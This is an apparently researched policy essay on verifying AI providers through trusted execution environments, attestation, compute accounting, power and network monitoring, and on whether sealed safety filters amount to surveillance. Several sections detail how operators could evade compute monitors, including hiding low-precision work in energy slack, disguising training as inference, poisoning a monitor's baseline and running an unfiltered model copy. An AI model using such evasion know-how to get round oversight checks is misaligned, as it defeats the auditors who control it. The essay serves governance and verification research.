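An auditor could reduce the reliance on any one manufacturer by requiring proof from two. This works well for checking results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a given manufacturer's keys are compromised, and that the two risks are independent. If an auditor has a log entry recomputed on both an Intel and an AMD machine, a forger needs both keys, and the chance of that is

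0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

For privacy, the same arrangement makes things worse. Both machines have to decrypt the prompt, so an attacker needs only one of the keys, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

A TEE that combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA chip is an example of the second case, because both handle the readable prompt. Splitting the prompt into secret shares would avoid this, but it would add the large overhead of multi-party computation.

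Independence is also doubtful when the same government has influence over both manufacturers. Two rival states might each want a chip from a company they trust, and each would then have to accept the other's chip. That could work for spot checks on prompts the auditors wrote, because those prompts would contain no user's secrets.

### Who is kept out

Today's systems plausibly stop a curious employee from reading users' chats. In a service built like Apple's, with no remote login and no general logging, customer support and operations staff have no ordinary way to see a chat. Seeing one would take an attack that leaves traces or needs access to the building.

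TEEs also stop many ordinary intruders. Someone who steals an administrator's password or takes over the hypervisor gets only ciphertext, provided the TEE is switched on, the firmware is current and the code inside has no serious flaw. The events of November 2026 show that smaller companies don't reliably meet those conditions. Large companies may do better, but WhatsApp's system had 8 serious flaws before its audit, despite Meta's resources.

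A provider that wants to read chats is harder to stop, because it writes the software. Even if users' apps reject any software that isn't in the public log, a provider that owns its servers could open one up and attach a device to the memory. For a company with a reputation to protect, the risk that an employee would expose the snooping may be a better deterrent than the hardware.

Manufacturers don't promise that TEEs will withstand an owner with a laboratory, and a state that can influence a manufacturer can defeat them without one. TEEs can therefore support a regulator's checks on a company that has more to lose than gain from cheating. Between rival governments, an attestation would be only about as trustworthy as the physical security of the machine that signed it, so inspectors would need to control access to the building, seal the servers and choose the chips themselves.

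## Showing that no computation escapes the checks

An attestation covers one virtual machine. The hypervisor that started it can start a second one on the same server, with the same model but no safety filter. Neither machine can detect what the other is doing, because trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to isolate them. The first machine's attestation and log entries would still be genuine.

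An auditor needs completeness, the property that no relevant computation takes place outside the checks. Nobody can realistically prove that there is no hidden computing, so Gloria Z asks instead for an upper bound on a company's undeclared computing power. How low the bound must be depends on the rule being checked.

### What 1% of a data center can do

In Gloria Z's example, a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the operator secretly diverts 1% of them:

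10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second.

At that rate, 10^24 operations take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. (Gloria Z rounds this to 100.)

The figure of 10^24 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), which proposes a treaty banning training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. At full speed, the diverted GPUs would pass the lower threshold in 28 hours and the upper one in under four months. Real training doesn't use a chip's full speed, but even at half speed they would pass the upper threshold in less than eight months, so an annual inspection could come too late.

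Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also expect the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to keep falling. Historically, it has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, the hidden GPUs could take just 13 days to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today.

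It is even harder to verify that every answer passes through a safety filter. The hidden training run needs 100 GPUs for months, but an unfiltered copy of a finished model needs only one server to answer a few favored customers. An auditor who could show that at most 1% of the work was hidden would learn a lot about large training runs but almost nothing about whether such a server exists.

### Five kinds of evidence

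| Evidence | What it can detect | Maturity | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from every chip | Known chips running unapproved software | Built into some recent AI chips | Almost nothing |
| Counts and other readings from the chip | Training, or more work than the operator declared | Tested on nine GPU models, but needs tamper-proof readings | Little if coarse, secrets if fine-grained |
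| Power and network measurements | Training, or very large discrepancies | Power: tests on single GPUs and simulations | How busy the service is, possibly more with fast probes |
| Timed memory challenges | Undeclared data in a GPU's memory | Laboratory prototype | Almost nothing |
| Samples of network traffic | Requests missing from the log | Proposed designs | Times and sizes, with content opened only in a TEE |

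Attestation from every chip is the most direct approach. If each GPU had to prove that it was working for an approved virtual machine, an unapproved virtual machine would have no GPU to use. The auditor would have to request attestations from all the chips at once and at unpredictable times, or the operator could move a GPU from one virtual machine to another between checks. The auditor would also need a full list of the chips, which Scher and colleagues propose compiling from supply-chain records, mandatory reports, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Older chips that can't attest would have to be switched off or monitored in some other way, and anyone with a stolen signing key could still forge attestations.

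### Counting operations

An auditor could add up all the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this "compute accounting" as medium and estimates that it would take less than a year to develop.

The sums are unlikely to be precise enough to find a missing 1%. If the declared work comes to half of the theoretical maximum, the other half may have been idle time or hidden work. Companies can also make honest mistakes in their declarations. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company might declare 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

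Readings from the chip itself would help detect hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. A classifier could use these to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The classifier also mistook about 3% of other runs for training, so there would be about 300 false alarms if each of the 10,000 GPUs ran one such job. The readings contain no prompts or model weights. But they pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari assume future hardware that prevents the operator from faking them.

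More detailed counters can leak secrets. A program may run a different number of instructions depending on whether a digit of a secret key is 1 or 0, so someone who reads the instruction count often enough can work out the key. In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues used this to attack AMD's SEV-SNP, which lets the host read such counters for a protected virtual machine. According to Jarke (2024), in *New Vulnerability in AMD's Virtual Machines*, they found 228 counters that could reveal something about the data. Cloud companies could switch the counters off, but they use them to monitor their systems' performance, and some security tools use them to detect malicious software.

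*TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025), a later defense, suggests that an inspector and a user can both get most of what they need. It groups the counts into short time windows and adds small random errors. The host can still read the counters hundreds of times a second, and no reading is off by more than 1,024. Attacks that had taken 0.58 to 429 seconds now took from one day to more than two years, while the computer slowed down by less than 0.09%. An error of 1,024 hardly matters to an inspector who is looking for 10^22 operations. However, these counters are on the main processor, not the GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off a GPU's profiling tools, so an inspector would need a coarse, tamper-proof counter that GPUs don't yet have.

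### Measuring electricity

The auditor owns the power meter on the supply cable, so the operator can't fake its readings. However, the readings are an unreliable way to count operations, because the energy per operation varies and an operator can exploit that.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used by a 16-bit operation on NVIDIA's A100 at between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could run the declared work on numbers that take little energy while the auditor had to allow for numbers that take the most. Each declared operation would then leave as much as 1.09 picojoules unused, enough for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power leaves some more energy for hidden work.

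Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed either of two limits:

energy: 2.14 × h + 0.26

time: 2 × (1 − h)

The time limit has a factor of 2 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal about 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out about 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could have performed in the whole period at its declared precision. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could have used.

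The bound falls to 0.059 if the auditor reruns the declared work on similar hardware, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes that the hidden work uses at least as much energy as the real AI workloads in the tests. No deployable method can yet confirm the clock speed. Even 0.059 is almost six times the 1% in the example. If the bound held for a whole data center, which nobody has shown, the hidden work could reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days.

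### Recognizing training by its rhythm

Electricity use is much better evidence of what kind of work is running. Training repeats a cycle in which the chips calculate, exchange results and update the model, while inference is less regular.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. Five-second recordings let them distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. The most successful disguise mixed small updates, each changing only a few of the model's parameters, into ordinary inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule that checked for the brief dip in power during each update.

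In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the auditor records the supply current of the operator's own chip during permitted work and treats anything unlike it as suspicious, so the method needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method is vulnerable if the initial recording includes forbidden work. In one test, after Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one of the hidden runs completely, and its behavior on permitted work did not reveal the problem. Auditors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

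A meter for the whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

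Network measurements could add to this, since training also produces a distinctive pattern of traffic. But none of these methods would help much in detecting an unfiltered second copy of an approved model. It would do almost the same calculations as the filtered copy, so its power use would probably look like permitted inference.

A slow meter reveals little about users beyond how busy the service is, but faster probes carry more risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used side channels to reconstruct users' text from how some models send each token to different specialized parts. They also found that their detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the readings, so an auditor has little reason to collect the rest.

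### Memory challenges and traffic samples

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) test a GPU without relying on its attestation. The auditor fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then sends a new random number at an unpredictable moment. The GPU has to combine this number with the stored data in a calculation that reads from scattered locations in memory. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for something else, fetching it takes longer and the answer arrives late.

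Suppose a declared model and its working data fill 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. The auditor could fill the other 20, leaving no room for a second model. The auditor could also challenge the declared model's weights directly, as Gloria Z suggests, to detect a swap. Neither test involves users' data. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as rough indicators rather than proofs. Their method can identify a GPU's type but not the individual chip, so an undeclared GPU of the same type could answer in place of a declared one. A correct answer also doesn't show that the approved model's filter ran, since the operator can use the model without it.

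Sampling the traffic comes closer to solving that problem because, unlike the spot checks described earlier, it can find requests that the operator never logged. In one design that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, where the auditor picks packets at random. The operator must then show that each packet belongs to a logged request and repeat the work inside a TEE. If an unfiltered server communicated through the gateway, the auditor would eventually pick a packet with no matching log entry.

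The auditor would see the times and sizes of messages, which can identify people, and would have to be sure that no other cable left the building. A hidden training run might also send almost nothing through the gateway for months. Traffic samples are therefore better for checking inference, and power measurements for checking training.

### The Oxford study

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which AI agreements countries could verify. They concluded that countries cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected much less progress on AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret.

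One proposal describes two ways to verify data centers. The first uses the confidential computing features already in some AI chips. The second adds new network devices that record a cryptographic commitment to all traffic. In both cases, a separate data center that the rival countries build and guard together would later open the commitments and check the work, without showing the data to either side. A country could use both methods at once, so that a flaw in one company's chips would not defeat the whole system.

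Both methods combine attestation with physical inspection. Inspectors from both sides would examine all the hardware, then monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks. Since inspectors can't fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, Harack and colleagues see an advantage in separate verification devices. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rivals could make them together in an older factory. The researchers estimate that such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's supply.

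The power measurements of 2026 support part of this view. They show that a device outside the chip can recognize training, at least on one GPU, and that hiding training from it can take substantial resources. They also show that a power meter alone is a poor way to count operations. Five years still looks like a reasonable estimate for large training runs, but it seems optimistic for a single unfiltered server unless inspectors can account for every chip and cable.

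### Models that anyone can download

Even a complete system covers only the machines inside it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without an access check, a filter or a log. A model with 120 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100.

The owner can also retrain it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as inference, because the backward pass (the step that works out how to adjust the model) costs twice as much as producing an answer. Retraining that model on 10 million tokens would therefore take about

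6 × 120 billion × 10 million = 7.2 × 10^18 operations.

That is less than a thousandth of the treaty's lower threshold, so nobody would have to report it.

Two of the models that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, have published weights, and both took more than 10^24 operations to train. The treaty would prevent new training on that scale, but it could not recall these models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would need more invasive measures to control the use of models as well as their training.

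Provider-side checks can therefore enforce only conditions on a model whose weights the provider keeps secret, such as who may use it and which filter must run, limits on training that needs thousands of chips, and rules for companies that host published models for others. They can't guarantee that nobody gets a particular kind of answer from any AI. A strict filter on a secret model makes a difference only while that model can do something dangerous that published models can't, and only if nobody steals the weights.

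### Watching the owners of hardware

The obvious response to these gaps is to monitor more hardware. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would mainly affect companies and universities. Sixteen chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

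If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to shrink just as fast to give the same protection, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They propose instead to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would mean interviewing and tracking perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. They concede that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

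A register of large chip clusters does not meet the working definition of mass surveillance, because it contains no one's conversations. Meters that show whether a data center is training a model don't meet it either. Software that reported what people ran on their own computers could easily meet it. It would collect information from people who had never used an AI company's service, and its owner could update it to look for something else.

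It is probably best to limit the checks to clusters large enough to train a powerful model. People, including some who mean harm, could then still run published models at home without a filter. Governments that find this unacceptable would do better to act before a developer publishes a dangerous model, because afterwards they could enforce a filter only by inspecting private computers.

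## Whether automatic scanning that no person reads is still surveillance

Almost anyone would call software that inspected people's home computers surveillance. A safety filter in a provider's own data center is harder to classify. It processes every conversation, but no person reads any of them if the filter runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and releases at most a short safety signal.

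Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messenger Signal and now runs a private AI chat service, considers ordinary AI filters surveillance. In an October interview, he said the AI industry's system of mass surveillance was larger and more efficient than any before it (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He meant services that score everything users do and send the worst cases to human reviewers. A sealed filter has no such reviewers, so calling it surveillance would require a separate argument.

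### The spell-checker argument

The case that a sealed filter is not surveillance goes like this:

1. Surveillance harms people through what others learn about them, or can do to them as a result.
2. A sealed filter tells others almost nothing.
3. Outsiders can check that it tells them no more than that.
4. It is therefore no worse than a spell-checker, which also processes every word and which nobody considers a spy.

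Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, comes close to this ideal. It runs conversations with Meta's AI assistant inside the TEEs that WhatsApp already used for summaries. Christakis and Swire (2026) explain in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that safety classifiers run next to the model inside the TEE. If one blocks a prompt, the user gets an encrypted refusal, and Meta's other systems receive neither the prompt nor the verdict. Such a filter clearly falls outside the working definition of mass surveillance because it leaves no readable text for anyone to keep or search.

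The claim that a filter reveals almost nothing to others is weaker for services that send out a safety signal. A signal of only five bits can attach "child abuse, severity 4" to an account number, which is a serious accusation. Outsiders can check the limits only if they can examine the filter as well as its hash, and if the hardware works.

A safety filter also differs from a spell-checker in whom it serves. A spell-checker serves the writer, who can ignore it or turn it off, while the filter serves someone else, who decides what it looks for and what happens when it finds something.

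### People who hold back

People may censor themselves when they know a machine is screening what they write. A teenager might not ask about a drug overdose, even if the filter would have allowed the question without reporting it to anyone. This harm occurs even though no one has learned anything, so the argument's premise is incomplete.

The best reply is that people mostly fear consequences. A filter that can only refuse to answer gives them little reason to hold back their questions, and a chatbot that is credibly private may lead them to ask more. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, points out that someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask at all, and that European fundamental-rights law gives weight to this loss.

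That reply works well when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot whose staff can read the chats, but less well when it is a private chatbot with no filter. It also depends on users believing the promise, and few will ever look at an attestation. Someone who has heard only that "the AI scans your messages" may hold back just as much as before.

### Verdicts with consequences

Automatic scanning can lead to someone losing an account or being visited by the police, even if no person has read the conversation. Sealing the conversation can make a mistake worse, because no reviewer can open it and see that the user is writing a crime novel. In the earlier example of a large service, there were about 1,000 false flags for every true one.

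Defenders of sealed filters can answer that the penalty causes this harm, not the scan. That is a good answer if the provider follows the policy suggested earlier of blocking a flagged request but requiring more evidence before closing an account or calling the police.

But attestation can't enforce that policy, because it only proves what the software in the TEE does, and the provider closes accounts and calls the police outside the TEE. A customer could verify that only a category and a severity left the TEE and still not know whether one flag is enough to get their account closed. The only technical guarantee comes from sending no signal about individual users, as in the Incognito Chat design. Otherwise users need a contract or a law that limits what the provider may do with the signal.

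### The power to change the list

A small change to its policy file could make a filter that looks for instructions for making pathogens look for plans for a protest. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. By the same reasoning, the power to change what a filter looks for matters even if nobody uses it.

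Signed monitoring plans and public logs are the strongest reply to the concern that a provider could use its scanning power in secret, since the provider would then need someone's agreement or would at least leave evidence. An ordinary provider also has more power already, because it can read everything its users write.

Still, this objection seems the most serious of the four. A company with no filter can tell a government that it has no means of searching its users' conversations. Once a filter covers everyone, adding a category takes little work, and the company has to argue about which searches are acceptable. A log can show that the list of categories has changed, but it can't prevent the change.

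### Treating everyone as a suspect

Police normally need a reason to search someone. A universal filter searches everyone in order to find the few who deserve suspicion.

Some universal checks don't feel like accusations, however. Email services scan every message for spam, and pharmacists check every prescription to decide what to hand over, not to investigate the customer. Christakis and Swire note a similar difference between chatbots and messengers, in that a messaging company carries other people's conversations while an AI company operates one end of the conversation. It has good reason to check its product's replies before sending them.

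This reply justifies a filter that decides whether the model answers, but not one that reports the person who asked. Similarly, checking prescriptions wouldn't entitle a pharmacist to send the police a daily list of odd requests. The same classifier can do either job, so the difference is what information leaves the TEE and what the recipient does with it.

Marlinspike would avoid the problem by monitoring the models instead of their users. AI labs would train narrow models, each to recognize one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check the general ones. Labs can do much of this in tests, without any user's data. But software has to process users' conversations to check a model's answers in live use, which again raises the question of whether automatic scanning is surveillance.

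### Apple's plan to scan photos

The closest precedent for a sealed filter is Apple's August 2021 plan to find child abuse images on people's devices. An iPhone would have computed a fingerprint of each photo on its way to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, such a fingerprint stays the same if someone resizes the picture. Cryptography would have hidden the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff could then have looked at reduced copies of the matching photos and reported the user.

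Apple also planned to limit the list to fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organizations under different governments, and to publish a hash of the whole list so that users could confirm they all had the same one. These measures resemble the signed scope and public log that researchers now propose for AI.

It failed anyway. The main technical critique came from Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), a group of computer scientists that included Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, they accept that little or no information would leave the device unless the scan found something. But they conclude that scanning on users' devices creates serious risks for everyone, because it can fail, criminals can evade it, and those in control can abuse it. They also reject the idea that it is a security feature.

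Apple gave up the plan in December 2022, according to the timeline in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). The blog Cryptography Engineering counts the plan among Apple's big mistakes because it would have allowed governments to impose many kinds of scanning. Apple came to a similar view, warning in a 2023 letter to a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

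Experts who accepted the claim that the scan would leak little still objected to the power to decide what went on the list. The episode doesn't prove that a limited scan must grow, since Apple never switched this one on.

### The EU's child-abuse regulation

The European Union has argued about the same question since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics call Chat Control, which originally included scanning encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, although opponents quoted by Tsai said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

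By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). For all other content, they still disagreed about whether services may scan all their users voluntarily or must scan those under suspicion, according to Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. The European Parliament wanted searches only for known images, only of specific users and only with a judge's approval. At least nine governments wanted to let companies also search for new images and for grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them).

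*Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports, citing a Council document, that the governments' negotiator had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), which was published on a campaigner's website. On December 9, *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse* (Lekander, 2026) reported that the talks had ended without agreement.

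An interim EU regulation lets companies continue voluntarily scanning unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted ones. The EU has therefore protected encrypted messages from this scanning without deciding whether scanning everyone is acceptable in principle. The Parliament's position requires suspicion before a search, so it would rule out a universal filter that reports users, however well sealed the filter is.

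### What moving the scan to a server changes

| | Scan on the user's phone | Scan in a TEE on the provider's server |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Potentially anything on the phone | Only what the user sends |
| Why the data is there | The phone is the user's own | The model needs it to answer |
| Who can study the filter | Anyone able to take the software apart | Whoever gets a copy from the provider |
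| What privacy depends on | The phone's software | The provider's software, the TEE and the chip maker |
| Who chooses the list | The company, perhaps under government pressure | The same |
| Who gets scanned | Everyone | Everyone |

A filter on a chatbot's server checks prompts that users have already chosen to send to a machine that must process them, so it doesn't extend into the private notes and family photos on their devices. It is also harder to attack than a filter on the device. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had rebuilt its fingerprinting program from copies on people's devices and found different pictures with the same fingerprint.

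That secrecy is a disadvantage for users, who have more trouble finding out what the filter does. Moving the scan to a TEE also doesn't affect the last two rows of the table, which were at the center of the dispute over Apple's plan.

### EFF's case against TEEs in secure messaging

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, September 2026) argues that TEEs do not reconcile AI with secure messaging. Companies that offer encrypted messaging promise that only the people in a conversation can read it, and end-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the company can't. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but some features need more computing power than a phone has, so the messages go to a company's server. The ACLU, an American civil liberties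 group, also sees AI as a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of encrypted messages.

EFF is right about the limits of the guarantee. Christakis and Swire are much more favorable to Meta's system, but they also acknowledge that it depends on hardware, software and outside companies in ways that ordinary encrypted messaging does not. Better engineering can reduce these risks, but it can't make a TEE's protection a mathematical guarantee.

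Running a chatbot in a trusted execution environment (TEE) improves privacy. The server has to process the prompt, and computing on encrypted data is still far too slow and expensive for a large model, so the realistic alternative is a server whose operator can read everything. Sending messages from an encrypted messenger to a TEE reduces privacy, because the messenger can deliver them without any server decrypting them.

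Messaging also raises a problem of consent. When someone asks an AI to summarize a group chat, it processes their friends' messages too. EFF demands that AI on a device never get access to encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in, and that users have an accessible way to turn that access off. One person's opt-in doesn't cover the others, so it would be better to let any member of a chat turn AI features off for everyone. A friend could still copy the text into a chatbot, but encryption doesn't prevent that either.

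An AI feature also gives an encrypted messenger a new server where software can process readable messages. A government that couldn't get scanning into the messenger itself might demand it on that server. Companies are under commercial pressure to build such features anyway. De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues note in *AI Assistants* that WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung have all added AI assistants to encrypted messaging. Signal, by contrast, released an update in November that tries to keep AI agents on the phone out of private chats and is on by default, according to Klosowski (2026) in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*.

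### Duties to report what a filter finds

American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. One reason is that if the government made companies search, courts could treat the companies as its agents, and the Constitution might then require warrants for the searches.

It is unclear whether a provider "knows" what a classifier has found inside a TEE. If nothing leaves the TEE, the provider can plausibly say it knows nothing. If the classifier sends out the label "child abuse material", the provider knows that such material may be present but has no image to report. A service that allows images would have to settle this before launch. Incognito Chat avoids much of the problem by handling only text.

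The usual starting point for threats of violence is a California case in which a patient told his therapist in 1969 that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental health professional with good reason to think a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, as Cobb County Courier's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* recounts.

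In 2026, it was still unsettled whether AI companies have a similar duty. OpenAI's chief executive has compared chats with an AI to confidential talks with a therapist. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, replied that such confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). American law allows a company to tell the police about an emergency that threatens someone's life. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, but only once they become aware of them. It isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

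Lawsuits may settle this question in the United States. In April 2026 plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California over deaths in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which the company had failed to alert the police about beforehand. They and other plaintiffs argue that AI companies knew, or should have known, that their systems could cause harm. Christakis and Swire argue that such cases create a perverse incentive, because a company that monitors carefully produces evidence that can be used against it. A sealed service removes most of that evidence. Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have known, but they would have to challenge how it designed the filter instead of how it handled one conversation.

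That could be an improvement, since a badly designed filter affects every user. But it would be little comfort to a family whose relative died after a warning that nobody could read. Some leads would also be lost, though Christakis and Swire point out that police would still have location records, device data and cloud backups.

### Secret orders to change the code

A provider that can't read chats can still be ordered to make them readable. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the government require companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied, and generally forbids the companies to reveal the order. Australia's government has a similar power, but may not use it to require a "systemic weakness". China's counter-terrorism law requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption. In 2016, the FBI asked a US court to make Apple write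 software to unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that this would weaken the security of all iPhones, and the FBI got into the phone another way before higher courts could rule.

A government could therefore order a secret change in some countries, and the law on this is unsettled in others. A transparency log makes some of these orders hard to keep secret:

| What the order requires | What the log would show |
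|---|---|
| Software that copies every chat | A new release, and its purpose if the code is public |
| Software that copies one person's chats | The same, because even a special version needs an entry |
| A new target on a secret filter list | A new hash, with no hint of what it means |
| A setting that the measurement doesn't cover | Nothing |
| An app that no longer checks the server | Nothing |
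| A false attestation signed with a chip maker's key | Nothing, because it can name an approved release |

The first two rows are valuable. Gloria Z lists public logs among the defenses against a backdoor aimed at a single user, the kind an investigator with a secret order would want. If the provider left the backdoored software out of the log, users' apps would not connect, and the outage would attract attention.

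The setting in the fourth row is a realistic danger, because Trail of Bits found gaps of that kind in WhatsApp's system before launch. Even a visible entry might not help quickly, because it would appear among many ordinary updates, the company might be forbidden to explain it, and outsiders might wait weeks for the program.

A government can also apply pressure openly. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from Britain after reports of a secret order to provide access. A log cannot keep a private service available, but users at least know when the service has been withdrawn.

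### Checking a government's own AI

Gloria Z notes that the auditor who requests attestations doesn't have to be a government body, and that the same method could verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

Suppose a law lets a tax agency use a language model to search tax returns for fraud, but not for donors to an opposition party. The agency could run the model in a TEE that accepts only questions on a list signed by the agency and an independent privacy regulator. A public log would record each version of the list and the number of searches of each type. Journalists and campaigners could then check that the list contained only fraud questions, though they could not see any tax returns.

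The agency could get around this by running another model on a machine outside the scheme. A government can keep inspectors out of a secret building more easily than a company can, and it can pressure chip makers.

However, the agency's second model would be useless for this purpose if it couldn't read the tax returns. The returns could be encrypted, with a key service run by the regulator releasing the key only to the approved program. Controlling access to one set of records this way is much easier than accounting for every chip in the country. It would work best for new records that the agency collects in encrypted form from the start, because nobody can prove that a government has deleted its old copies.
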